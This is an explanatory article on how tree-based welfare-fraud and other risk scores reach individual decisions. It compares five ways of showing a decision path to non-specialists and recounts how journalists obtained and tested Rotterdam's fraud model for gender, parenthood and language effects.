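# Decision paths in tree-based risk scores: what they show caseworkers and the people scored

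## How a decision tree turns a person's record into a risk score

A decision tree is a model that sorts a person by a sequence of questions, where each answer determines the next question. Some public bodies use models built from decision trees to score the risk that a welfare recipient is committing fraud, that a person under arrest will reoffend, or that a child will come to harm. Officials use the resulting number to choose whom to investigate or how urgently to act. Every person takes a single route through a tree, from the first question to a final number, so an agency can draw that route and show it to the caseworker or the person scored. Whether the drawing explains the score depends partly on how the tree's questions were chosen and partly on what the reader needs to do with the score.

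### One tree, one claimant

A small, invented decision tree scores a claimant's risk of benefit fraud from 0 to 1. It uses three facts from the claimant's record: age, days at the current address, and missed appointments with the benefits office.

```
Age under 30?
├─ yes → At this address under 365 days?
│         ├─ yes → 0.60
│         └─ no  → 0.30
└─ no  → Fewer than 2 missed appointments?
          ├─ yes → 0.20
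          └─ no  → At this address under 365 days?
                    ├─ yes → 0.40
                    └─ no  → 0.55
```

A question's split threshold is the value at which it divides people. This tree has split thresholds at age 30, 365 days and 2 missed appointments. The tree's five end points are its leaves, and here each leaf holds a score. A decision path is the set of questions and answers that lead one person from the top of the tree to a leaf. The cut-off, which is not part of the tree, is the score at or above which the office flags a person for action. In this example it is 0.50.

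An invented claimant is 29, has spent 400 days at the same address and has missed 3 appointments. The claimant is under 30, so the path follows the "yes" branch. The next question is whether the claimant has spent under 365 days at the address. The answer is no, so the path ends at the leaf that holds 0.30. That is below the cut-off, so the office does not flag the claimant. The question about missed appointments is on the other side of the tree, so the score would still be 0.30 if the claimant had missed 30.

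The address question appears twice and, oddly, has opposite effects. For people under 30, a recent move raises the score from 0.30 to 0.60. For people aged 30 or over who have missed at least two appointments, it lowers the score from 0.55 to 0.40. It is hard to imagine an official writing that rule, and officials do not write the rules in a real tree.

### Where the questions come from

A developer gives software the records of people whose outcome is already known, and the software uses them to choose the tree's questions. Rotterdam used a tree-based score to pick welfare recipients for fraud investigation between 2017 and 2021. The city had data on 12,707 people it had previously investigated, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). Each case was labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud", according to the methodology of Lighthouse Reports, the investigative newsroom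 that obtained the model.

scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, a page from the manual of a widely used machine-learning library, describes the usual procedure for building a tree. The algorithm starts with all the past cases in one group. For each factor, it tries the possible split thresholds and measures how mixed the outcomes are in the two resulting groups. It keeps the split that leaves the groups least mixed, then repeats this within each group until the tree reaches a set depth or the groups become too small to divide.

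A common measure of mixing is the Gini impurity. For a yes-or-no outcome it comes to

$$2p(1-p),$$

where *p* is the share of fraud cases in the group. It is 0 when every case in the group has the same outcome and 0.5 when half of them are fraud.

Suppose the past cases behind the example tree included 200 people under 30, and investigators had found fraud in 90 of them. The impurity of that group is 2 × 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.495. Dividing it at 365 days at the address gives two groups of 100, with 60 fraud cases among the recent movers and 30 among the rest. Their impurities are 0.48 and 0.42, which average 0.45. Dividing the same 200 people at two missed appointments might give groups of 100 with 50 and 40 fraud cases, and an average impurity of 0.49. The address question separates the outcomes better, so the algorithm adds it to the tree. The algorithm compares different cutoffs for the same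 question, such as 300, 365 and 500 days, in the same way. Each leaf's score is the proportion of fraud cases in its group, here 0.60 for the recent movers and 0.30 for the rest.

The algorithm chose 365 days because that split divided one set of past cases slightly better than the alternatives did. Nobody enacted the number or decided that a year at one address makes a young claimant respectable. It may not even belong to the best possible tree, since the algorithm picks the best next split at each step and does not search through all the trees it could have built. Different data could produce a different number or a different question. According to scikit-learn's documentation, small variations in the data can produce a completely different tree. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) reports that when developers retrain a model on additional patients' records, the new model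 can differ notably from the old one. Rotterdam retrained its model every year.

The leaf scores also reflect any peculiarities of the past cases. Lighthouse Reports found that about half the people in Rotterdam's training data had the fraud label, while investigators found violations among only about 21 percent of a random sample of the city's welfare recipients. The label covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating. Age was by far the most important factor in the model, but the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880. Scores learned from data like these are too high to be read as the probability that an ordinary recipient has broken the rules. A leaf score of 0.30 can safely be read only as meaning that 30 percent of the past cases that reached that leaf had the label.

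### The cut-off is a different kind of number

Training sets the split thresholds from the data, while the cut-off depends on a decision about what to do with the scores. scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, which calls the cut-off a "decision threshold", compares producing a score to estimating the chance of rain, and acting on it to deciding whether to take an umbrella. The library's default cut-off is 0.5, which the manual calls far from ideal for most uses. In an insurance example from the manual, the cut-off that best serves the company is about 0.02, although the model's scores are the same under either cut-off.

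In the example tree, a cut-off of 0.50 flags people whose records end at the leaves scored 0.55 and 0.60. Lowering the cut-off to 0.40 also flags people aged 30 or over with a recent move and two or more missed appointments. Lowering it to 0.30 flags the example claimant too. The tree itself stays the same throughout, so a drawing of the claimant's path would not explain why a score of 0.30 is now grounds for an investigation when it wasn't before.

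Agencies set cut-offs in various ways. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker needs a supervisor's approval to close a child-welfare report without an investigation if the score for out-of-home placement is 18 or more, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Rotterdam ranked its recipients and referred the top 10 percent. Under a ranking, a person can cross the cut-off because other people's scores have fallen, even if their own record and the model haven't changed. People chose both of these cut-offs, unlike the 365-day threshold, so a council or a court can ask them to defend the choice.

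### From one tree to hundreds

The statistician Leo Breiman graded decision trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, a verdict that *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* repeats. Developers who want better predictions therefore tend to use an ensemble, a model that combines many trees. According to scikit-learn's *Ensembles*, the two best-known kinds are gradient boosting and random forests. Gradient boosting fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier trees, adds up the outputs of all the trees and converts the sum into a probability. A random forest grows its trees separately and combines their votes or averages their outputs. Rotterdam used gradient boosting with 500 trees of up to nine questions each, drawing on 315 pieces of information about every recipient. A person scored by such a model has 500 decision paths, and the leaf at the end of each path holds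 only a contribution to the person's score.

### Who reads the score, and for what

A caseworker deciding whether to follow a score usually has to weigh it against information the model lacks. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) report a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, among child-protection teams that decide which reported families to investigate. For a random share of families, the teams could look up a risk score from 1 to 20, but they were not told why it was high or low. They consulted it in at least 73 percent of those decisions and did not follow it mechanically. Children's hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21 percent relative to the control group. The teams' discussion notes suggest that the score shifted their attention to information it did not contain, such as a recent change in a family's circumstances. The model was a logistic regression, not a tree,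 so the trial did not test decision-path displays. But it shows that staff can use a score well without seeing how it was calculated, at least when they have knowledge of their own to add.

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) say an explanation should help the person scored understand why the decision was made, give them grounds to contest it, and tell them what they could change to get a better result next time. People's own questions go beyond these aims. For *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people with little knowledge of AI, half of them about a scoring system that Austria's employment service had planned for job-seekers but never put into live use. The job-seekers and counsellors among them could ask anything they liked before voting on whether it should be adopted. Across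 the interviews, people wanted to know whether the data were correct, which factors the system considered and why, what mistakes it was likely to make, what it was for, and who was responsible for it. A drawn path covers only part of the question about factors, by showing which ones counted for this person.

A path is least useful for checking whether the data were right. Suppose a clerk had typed 40 days instead of 400 into the example claimant's record. The path would now end at 0.60, and the office would flag the claimant. The office could give a counterfactual explanation, which states what changes to a person's data would have changed the result. Two such statements are true here. The claimant would have scored 0.30 with at least 365 days at the address, and would have scored 0.40 at age 30 or over with everything else the same. A claimant who hears the statement about the address will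 probably notice the typing error. A claimant who hears only the statement about age will get no help finding the error and may conclude that the office is prejudiced against young people, which could be a fair complaint but is not what went wrong.

Huang and Grote (2026) similarly argue in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to find errors in data. They also insist on distinguishing between wanting to change a future decision and wanting to overturn a past one. Advice on what to do next time assumes that the decision was sound, whereas a person who challenges a decision suspects that it was not. Their analysis covers fully automated decisions, but they note that a decision is harder to challenge when a caseworker uses the score to make it, because the person also has to find out how the caseworker interpreted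 the score.

### Understanding and oversight

The typing error also shows the difference between understanding a model and overseeing it. Understanding here means being able to say what the model does with a given record, by following the path and naming the leaf. Oversight is the ability to detect a bad result and correct it. A caseworker who reads "under 30, under 365 days, 0.60" from the claimant's path has understood the tree, but the result is still wrong, and the caseworker will find out only by checking the address against another document.

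Caseworkers need more than the ability to detect errors. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when necessary. They hold that a person can intervene only with the insight to recognise that something needs doing and the control to do it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds sustained motivation as a requirement. A caseworker may know how to spot a bad address date and have the authority to cancel the flag, but still stop looking by the two-hundredth file.

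Understanding a model may not help people oversee it. In the best-known test, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some participants saw the model's formula, which used either two facts about the apartment or eight, and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw the two-factor formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But when the model priced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom, people who had seen a formula stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who had not.

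The researchers suspected information overload, and their last two experiments fit that explanation. When participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, those who saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier rounds. When participants saw an on-screen notice that the apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. The participants were laypeople pricing apartments with a linear formula, so the size of the effect may not carry over to caseworkers reading trees. But if information overload is the explanation, a plain prompt to check the address date might help the example claimant more than a well-drawn path.

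## Five ways to present one tree to people who are not specialists

To show the example claimant how the tree produced 0.30, an office can draw the whole tree, plot the claimant against past cases, write a sentence, print a table, or build an interactive page. All five can be accurate, but readers may learn different things from each. A reader might want to know which facts the tree used, how close the claimant was to a split threshold, what would change the result, and how the tree treats other people.

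For this claimant, the tree used age and time at the address. The claimant is 29, one year below the split at 30, and has been at the address for 400 days, 35 days past the split at 365. Moving to a new address would raise the score to 0.60. Turning 30 would raise it to 0.55, because the path would then follow the other side of the tree, which counts the claimant's three missed appointments. Either change would put the score above the cut-off of 0.50, and the claimant cannot avoid turning 30 within a year.

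### The whole tree with one path highlighted

The most familiar format is a diagram of the complete tree. Each question gets a box, a line runs from each answer to the next box, and each leaf carries its score. The designer then thickens or colours the lines that this claimant followed. In plain text it looks like this:

```
Age under 30?
├═ YES ═> At this address under 365 days?
│         ├─ yes ─> 0.60
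│         └═ NO ══> 0.30   (this claimant)
└─ no ──> Fewer than 2 missed appointments?
          ├─ yes ─> 0.20
          └─ no ──> At this address under 365 days?
                    ├─ yes ─> 0.40
                    └─ no ──> 0.55
```

The double lines mark the active branches, which are the ones on the claimant's path. A reader can see that the tree has a question about missed appointments and that the claimant never reached it. The drawing also shows everyone else's scores, and a patient reader can work out what would change the result by tracing another route with the claimant's own facts. For each question, though, the drawing shows only which side the claimant fell on, so a 19-year-old who has lived at one address since birth would get the same picture.

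Milborrow (2021), in *Plotting rpart trees with the rpart.plot package*, suggests ways to label trees for people unfamiliar with them. One option is to print "yes" and "no" at every question, since the software prints them only at the top by default. Milborrow thinks the clearest trees may be those that label both branches with their conditions, such as "under 30" and "30 or over". In the example tree, readers have to work out that "no" to "Fewer than 2 missed appointments?" means 2 or more. Labelling the branches "0 or 1" and "2 or more" would avoid this. The extra labels take up room, though, and can make the text in a larger tree too small to read.

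Names are also a problem, because drawing software usually takes them from the column headings in the data. One of the package's drawing functions shortens long names to as few as eight characters by default, according to its manual, Milborrow's *Plot 'rpart' Models* (2026). A column called `days_at_address` could reach the claimant as `days_at_`. Split thresholds can look odd too, because the tree-building software usually picks a value ending in .5 for a factor that comes in whole numbers. It would store the example tree's question as "fewer than 1.5 missed appointments". The package prints 2, which is easier to read and doesn't change anyone's path.

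### A plot at every question

dtreeviz, a free software library first released in 2018, replaces each question's box with a small chart. Parr (2023), in *Visualizing and interpreting decision trees*, calls it the most popular library of its kind, though Parr is one of its creators. Parr and Grover, in *How to visualize decision trees*, explain the design in enough detail to copy.

The chart is a histogram of the past cases that reached the question. The horizontal axis is the factor being tested, such as age, and the bars are stacked and coloured by outcome. A black wedge under the axis marks the split threshold and an orange wedge marks the person's value. If the orange wedge is to the left of the black one, the path goes left. Dashed boxes surround the questions on the path, and thick orange lines join them. Each leaf is a pie chart of outcomes, drawn larger when more past cases ended there.

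For the example claimant, the first chart would show the ages of all the past cases, with an orange wedge at 29 beside a black one at 30. The second would show time at the address for the under-30s only. Recent movers, mostly in the colour for fraud, would be to the left of the black wedge at 365 days. The rest, mostly in the other colour, would be to the right, with the orange wedge among them at 400. The claimant could see both that the margin was narrow and why the software divided people there. Parr and Grover consider it essential to show the reason for the division, which a viewer can see only if the chart relates the factor to the outcome.

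They also keep the axis the same every time a factor appears, which helps when a tree uses the address twice. With the two address charts on the same scale, a reader could see fraud cases concentrated among recent movers in one and among long-settled people in the other, a reversal that is easy to miss in a plain diagram.

A fixed axis can also hide the margin it is supposed to show. If some people in past cases had lived at one address for 20 years, the 35 days between the claimant and the split threshold would take up about half a percent of the chart's width. The wedges would overlap, so the numbers 400 and 365 need to be printed next to them. Much of this format's benefit comes from putting the person's value beside the split threshold, which a designer could do in any of the other formats with a few characters. The histogram also shows the past cases, which may be more useful to a caseworker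 than to the claimant.

Parr and Grover tried smooth curves instead of bars but gave them up because the curve was very misleading when only one or two past cases had reached a question. *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (2025) does use smooth curves. When a factor comes up again on a path, its chart also greys out the range that earlier answers have excluded, a feature that could be added to dtreeviz.

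Another layout shows a single path instead of the whole tree, drawn as a row of vertical scales, one for each question. *Interpretable Decisions Trees via Human-in-the-Loop-Learning* (Estivill-Castro, Gilmore and Hexel, 2022) describes a system that draws every past case as a line running from scale to scale and ends the line where the case fails to meet the path's condition. The reader can see how many cases remain at each step and how close a given person is to the cutoff. The lines for everyone who took another route have ended by the last scale, so this layout is poor at showing how the tree treats those people.

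### A written rule

The same path can be written as a sentence: "The score is 0.30 because the claimant is under 30 and has been at this address for at least 365 days."

Software can write this by following the path, turning each answer into a condition and joining the conditions with "and". If the path tests one factor more than once, the narrower condition replaces the wider one. In Milborrow's example, a tree predicts timber from the girth of cherry trees, and "under 16" followed by "under 12" becomes "under 12". dtreeviz prints a similar list, but not always in the order of the path. In a tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, the tree tests a penguin's flippers first, but the printed list starts with its bill. The order doesn't affect the result, but it could confuse someone comparing the list with the diagram.

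A sentence fits in a letter, and a caseworker can read it out over the phone. It shows clearly which facts the tree used, but little else. For example, it doesn't show the claimant how far they are from either split threshold. It correctly leaves out the missed appointments, which had no effect on this score. But a claimant who has missed three could reasonably conclude from the omission that missing appointments does no harm, which will stop being true at 30.

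The word "because" also makes being under 30 sound like a reason for the low score, even though the people who get the tree's highest score are under 30 too. The claimant can't learn this from the sentence.

Some tools pair the sentence with a picture. In *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022), pointing at any box highlights the route back to the top and displays the matching rule in a corner of the screen. dtreeviz now has an optional feature, described by Parr, Lapusan and Grover in *dtreeviz*, that sends the tree to a language model, prints the generated explanation beside the picture and answers typed questions about it. The explanation could be friendlier than a list of conditions, but it doesn't come directly from the tree as the plain rule does, so an office would have to check it before relying on it in a decision letter.

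### A table with one row per leaf

A decision table lists the rule for every leaf. The rows below are ordered by score, as in the rule listings that Milborrow describes, and the example claimant's row is in bold.

| Score | Age | Missed appointments | Days at this address | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 30 or over | 0 or 1 | any | no |
| **0.30** | **under 30** | **any** | **365 or more** | **no** |
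| 0.40 | 30 or over | 2 or more | under 365 | no |
| 0.55 | 30 or over | 2 or more | 365 or more | yes |
| 0.60 | under 30 | any | under 365 | yes |

The table is the best of the five for seeing how the tree treats other people. Each person matches exactly one row, and the last column applies the cut-off. Unlike the written rule, the word "any" shows the claimant that the tree has a question about missed appointments and that the answer made no difference in their case. The table doesn't show the order of the questions, but readers don't need it to find the right score.

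The claimant has to compare rows to find out what would change the result. The last row is easy to compare because it differs from the claimant's only in the address column. The effect of turning 30 is harder to find, because three rows begin with "30 or over" and the claimant must use the other two facts to choose the right one. Like the diagram, the table does not distinguish age 29 from age 19.

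An extra column can give the share of past cases behind each row. Milborrow uses a tree trained on *Titanic* passenger data as an example. Boys younger than nine and a half with fewer than three siblings or spouses aboard had a survival probability of 0.89, the highest in the table, but they made up only 2 percent of the passengers. Without the extra column, a reader might give that row as much weight as the one for women and girls, who made up 36 percent.

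A table gets longer with every leaf. *visTree* (2021) describes software that draws a separate panel for each leaf and recommends that users limit the number of leaves when they build the tree.

### Controls that move the path

The last format puts the diagram on a screen beside three controls, set to the claimant's record: age 29, 400 days, 3 missed appointments. When the reader moves a control, the software redraws the path for the altered record and shows the new score against the cut-off. The original path should stay visible as a faint line, with a button to go back to it.

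Suppose the claimant first raises the number of missed appointments from 3 to 30, and nothing changes. The claimant then resets it to 3 and changes the age to 30, which moves the path to the other side of the tree, where it ends at 0.55. Lowering missed appointments to 1 now reduces the score to 0.20. Without needing to know the term, the claimant has discovered an interaction, where the effect of one factor on the score depends on the value of another.

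Thearling, Becker and colleagues called the idea "understanding by doing" in *Visualizing Data Mining Models* (1998). They described a program that let users choose a person's type of work and education and watch the predicted income change. The program used a different kind of model, but the principle is the same. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) includes a recent version, a worked scenario in which a loan applicant's first change slightly improves the credit score but the loan is still refused, and a further change leads to approval.

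Controls are good for finding out what would change a result and how large the change would have to be. They are less good at showing how the tree treats other people, since the reader sees one imaginary person at a time and only the ones they think of trying. A curious reader will soon try most combinations of three facts, but hardly anybody would do so with the 315 facts in Rotterdam's model.

Letting people change one fact at a time can also mislead them. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) warns designers that factors are correlated. For example, when a patient's blood pressure rises, the heart rate often does too. The example tree has the same problem, because age and time at an address increase together. Another invented claimant has just turned 29, has been at the address for 100 days and has missed 3 appointments, which gives a score of 0.60. Moving the age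 control to 30 lowers the score to 0.40, below the cut-off. But by their thirtieth birthday, the claimant will have been at the address for about 465 days, and the real score will be 0.55. A control labelled "a year from now" that changed both facts together would show the correct score.

*PRAXA* (2025) analysed 141 publications on software for "what if" questions and found that existing systems are largely limited to single steps, even though people reason in several. A designer would therefore probably have to add the "year from now" control.

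None of this works on paper, but a printed letter can get part of the effect by drawing two paths in one diagram. The software in *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023) does this for the person whose result is being explained and a comparison case with a different result. The example claimant's letter could have a solid line to 0.30 and a dashed line to 0.55, labelled "the same person at 30".

### How many past cases went each way

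Any of the diagrams can also show how many past cases went down each branch. In *Understanding what machine learning produces* (1996), Cunningham, Humphrey and Witten of the University of Waikato in New Zealand designed pictures of cases flowing through a tree to answer the questions that users tended to ask about models of their own data. They also built a tool to draw the pictures automatically.

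The usual method today is to vary the width of the lines. In van den Elzen and van Wijk's *BaobabView* (2011), each line's width shows its share of the cases, and coloured bands within the line show the different outcomes. In the example tree, the 200 past cases under 30 would enter the left side as one line and split into two of equal width, with the fraud colour filling 60 percent of one and 30 percent of the other. *TimberTrek* (2022) has a switch that turns an ordinary tree diagram into one like this. R2D3's *A Visual Introduction to Machine Learning*, the animation that inspired dtreeviz, shows homes in New York and San Francisco as dots moving through a tree, and a reader can point at a dot to see its route.

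A tree diagram that uses line width to show how many cases follow each branch should state what the width is a share of. The data-analysis program Orange lets the user choose between each branch's share of all cases and its share of the cases at the question just above. Under the first option, the lines get thinner all the way down. Under the second, a branch with 3 of the 4 cases at a question is drawn as thick as one with three quarters of all cases, so a reader who doesn't know which option is on could badly overestimate the evidence behind a leaf.

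The choice of cases also matters. Past cases show how much evidence lies behind a score, but someone who asks how the tree treats other people probably means the people it is scoring now. The two groups can differ a lot, as they did in Rotterdam. Van den Elzen and van Wijk let users run a different dataset through the same tree, so a council could draw one picture with its past investigations and another with its current claimants.

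### When the tree outgrows the page

Each extra level of questions can double the number of leaves. Three levels allow up to 8, and nine levels allow up to $2^9 = 512$. The example tree has only four questions and five leaves but already fills a fair part of a page. To keep trees small enough to draw, TensorFlow's tutorial limits those in one example to five levels, including the leaves, so each has at most 31 boxes. This limit also changes the model, which may give some people different scores.

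A smaller tree may lose little accuracy. In a test on image data, van den Elzen and van Wijk built a tree partly by hand that used 29 boxes and 6 factors and was right 93.2 percent of the time. A standard algorithm's tree used 75 boxes and 12 factors and was right 94.5 percent of the time. Whether a tree that people can read is worth losing 1.3 percentage points of accuracy depends on what happens to the people it gets wrong.

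The alternative is to keep the large tree and open it in steps. Thearling and colleagues describe a program, MineSet, that displayed only the first few levels and revealed more as the user moved deeper. Microsoft's *Exploring the Decision Tree Model (Basic Data Mining Tutorial)* describes a viewer that starts with three levels. The company BigML instead chose what to hide by the number of cases. Donaldson (2012) explains in *Beautiful Decisions* that BigML's diagrams left out branches with less than 1 percent of the past cases, marked the box above them with a broken outline, and showed them when the user clicked. Users could change the limit with a slider, and the questions and answers for the selected path appeared in a side column to avoid cluttering the tree.

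Donaldson hides small branches on the grounds that they are often less relevant or reliable. That makes sense for an analyst who wants an overview, but it can hide information that a person being scored needs. People under 27 made up about 0.4 percent of Rotterdam's past cases, so a branch for them would have started out hidden, along with the evidence that the model had very little data on them.

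For an individual explanation, it makes more sense to open the active branches first, however few cases they hold, and leave the others closed but labelled. The example claimant, who is 29, would see the two questions on the path, the leaf at 0.60 that a move would lead to, and a closed box marked "30 or over: scores from 0.20 to 0.55", which most people that age would want to open.

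## Rotterdam's welfare-fraud score: how one changed answer leads to different questions

The closed box marked "30 or over" in the example claimant's diagram contains a question that has not affected the claimant's score so far. Rotterdam's welfare recipients had no such diagram of the model that scored them. Journalists took two years to obtain the model and work out how changing one fact about a person could alter the effect of the others.

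### What the score was for

Rotterdam has about 30,000 welfare recipients, too many for its staff to interview regularly. Each year the city re-examines some of them to check whether they still qualify for the benefits they receive. The city told Lighthouse Reports that until 2021 it chose them in three ways: by random draw, through a study of a particular theme, and with the risk model, which the consultancy Accenture had helped to build. The city typically investigated between 1,000 and 1,500 people a year from the top tenth of the model's ranking.

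Lighthouse Reports dates the model's first use to 2017, but the city gives 2018 in its privacy assessment of a planned replacement, *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage Ontwikkeling algoritme heronderzoeken (Pilotfase)* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023).

The 315 inputs included age, gender, neighbourhood, marital status and dozens of records of contact with the welfare office. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) lists some stranger ones, including the length of a person's last romantic relationship, how often they had emailed the city, whether they played sports, and a caseworker's opinion of their ability to influence others.

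The city and the journalists disagree about what a high score led to. In Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), a set of answers to a councillor's questions, the city says that a re-examination is a periodic conversation with an income adviser, not a fraud investigation. It says fraud investigations start from a tip or another concrete signal and have never used an algorithm. Lighthouse Reports found that some referrals led only to a check of bank statements or proof of address, but that others led to home visits in which investigators reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* reports that hundreds of people lost their benefits after a high score. The city's distinction also fits poorly with its own name for the project, "analytics uitkeringsfraude" (benefit-fraud analytics).

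According to the privacy assessment, the official conducting a re-examination interview did not know how the recipient had been selected. The city presents this as a guarantee of equal treatment, and it probably did stop some officials from assuming the worst. But it also meant that nobody at the interview could explain the score to the recipient. Rekenkamer Rotterdam, the city's Court of Audit, examined the model in 2021, and its report *gekleurde technologie* concludes that recipients could not properly see what part the algorithm had played in their invitation.

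The model's performance is also disputed. According to internal documents, it was 50 percent more accurate than random selection. If a random draw finds a violation in about 21 of every 100 cases, the model would find one in roughly 32. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, who reviewed the city's performance curve for Lighthouse Reports, called the model "essentially random guessing". The city replies in its privacy assessment that investigations prompted by the model led to more benefits being ended or clawed back than those prompted by random draws or themes. Both could be right about the figures, since a model can do better than a random draw and still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

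### How the journalists obtained it

Lighthouse Reports sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries, asking for the code, trained model and training data behind systems like Rotterdam's. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam released its code. The city first supplied the code used to train the model, a list of the inputs and their relative importance, performance evaluations and its data scientists' handbook. It released the trained model after about a year of further negotiation and the prospect of a court case. The journalists could see from the code how the city had built the model, but they needed the trained model to enter any record they chose and get its score.

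Rotterdam refused to release the training data, on privacy grounds. Instead, it sent the journalists a web page with a histogram for each input. The journalists found that the page's code contained the rows of data behind the charts, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city confirmed the mistake, reported it to its privacy officer and asked the journalists to delete the data. After consulting privacy experts and media lawyers, the journalists decided to keep it until publication.

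Feathers (2023) points out in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that the public learned how the model worked six years after its introduction and two years after the city stopped using it. That was too late to help anyone challenge an investigation while it was going on.

### Changing Sara's gender

Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED worked on the story together for six months. They invented two recipients to show how the model scored people. Sara is a single mother struggling financially, and Yusef is a migrant who speaks Arabic and shares a home.

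The methodology gives "Is your gender female?" as an example of a question. Suppose this question is at the top of a tree. Changing only Sara's recorded gender moves her to the other side of the tree, where the remaining questions may be entirely different. Her children might matter on only one side. The same fact could also appear on both sides with different split thresholds, or a "yes" could lead to higher leaf values than a "no" on one side and lower values on the other.

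A points system works very differently. If a form gives 2 points for being a woman and 3 for having children, changing Sara's gender takes away 2 points and leaves the other 3, so a reader who knows the points for each fact can add up anybody's score. In a tree, a fact's effect on the score can depend on the person's other answers. Lighthouse Reports describes Rotterdam's model as highly non-linear and warns that becoming a parent might affect a man's score and a woman's in very different ways.

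The same thing happens in the example tree, with age in the place of gender.

### The claimant's thirtieth birthday

When the example claimant turns 30, the score rises from 0.30 to 0.55 and the office flags the claimant. A letter explaining the previous day's score would have listed an age under 30 and at least 365 days at the same address. A letter explaining the new score would list an age of 30 or over, 2 or more missed appointments, and at least 365 days at the same address.

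The claimant had already missed the same three appointments the day before, when the path did not include the question about them. But a claimant who compared the letters would probably blame the appointments, since they are the new item on the list. The effect of the address has reversed, though it looks unchanged because both letters list it with the same answer. Being settled lowered the score at 29 and raises it at 30.

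Turning 30 improves a person's score for most combinations of the other two facts.

| Missed appointments | Days at this address | Score at 29 | Score at 30 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | under 365 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| 0 or 1 | 365 or more | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| 2 or more | under 365 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| **2 or more** | **365 or more** | **0.30** | **0.55** | **+0.25** |

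The example claimant is in the last row, the only one in which the score rises.

The effect of a recent move is just as inconsistent. It adds 0.30 to the score of anyone under 30, subtracts 0.15 for people aged 30 or over who have missed 2 or more appointments, and makes no difference for people of that age who have missed fewer. To say whether moving house makes a claimant look riskier, an official would need to know the claimant's age and, if they are 30 or over, how many appointments they have missed.

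A single path drawn without the rest of the tree can't show any of this. It gives the person's answers and final score, but whether an answer raised or lowered that score depends on the leaves the person did not reach. The claimant's path at 30 includes "at least 365 days at this address" but doesn't show that this answer raised the score. Most readers would assume it lowered the score, because a stable address seems to count in a person's favour.

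A single path also cannot show discrimination, because that depends on how the model would have scored someone else. If Sara's path began with "female", she would know that the tree had used her gender, but she would need to see a man's path to know whether it had counted against her. The example tree has five leaves, so the office could solve this problem by printing all of them. Rotterdam's model had 500 trees, so the journalists compared scores instead of paths.

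### Scoring everyone twice

The simplest way to look for a gender gap is to score everybody in the data and compare the women's scores with the men's. Lighthouse Reports did this first. But the women may also differ from the men in age, language or debts, so a gap in scores might have nothing to do with the question about gender.

For a second test, the journalists made two copies of the training data. They changed every person in one copy to a man and every person in the other to a woman, left the rest of each record alone, and ran both copies through the model. Each person now had two scores that differed only because of the recorded gender. The standard of fairness behind this test is

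$$P(d=1 \mid G=1, C=c) = P(d=1 \mid G=0, C=c),$$

where *d* = 1 means that the model flags the person, *G* is the group, and *C* stands for all the other characteristics, which take the same values *c* on both sides. In words, two people who are alike except for their gender should be equally likely to get a flag. The journalists used a cut-off that put the highest-scoring 10 percent of the original training data in the high-risk group, following the city's own practice.

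Women's scores were on average 0.01 higher than men's in the plain comparison and almost 0.02 higher in the two-copy test. Being recorded as a woman raised a person's score, but other differences between the women and men in the data offset part of this effect. For example, Lighthouse Reports suggests that the women's Dutch may have been better. Parents were in the high-risk group at almost 1.7 times the expected rate in the plain comparison, but at only 1.09 times when the journalists gave everyone one child and changed nothing else. Most of the parents' overrepresentation therefore came from things that tend to go with having children, such as having been in a relationship.

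The gap in scores was only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the model flagged 1.25 times as many people when they were all women as when they were all men. A small difference can have this effect if many people score just below the cut-off, because a slight rise moves many of them above it.

The journalists also checked whether the gender gap depended on having children. On average, being a woman added 0.018 to the score of a person with children and 0.022 to the score of a person without. The two factors therefore interact slightly, so having children raised women's average score by 0.004 less than it raised men's.

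Language made a much larger difference. The model had about 20 inputs on it, including whether a person had passed the Dutch language requirement for welfare recipients. When the journalists gave everyone poor Dutch scores, the model was about 2.22 times as likely to flag them as when they gave the same people good scores. The model had no input for ethnicity, so no path could include a question about it. But the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has found that selecting people as high-risk by their language is indirect discrimination on the basis of origin. On a highlighted path, the condition "language requirement not passed" would look like a matter of paperwork rather than origin.

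The journalists compared ages ten years apart and found that scores fell steadily as people got older. Changing age alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559.

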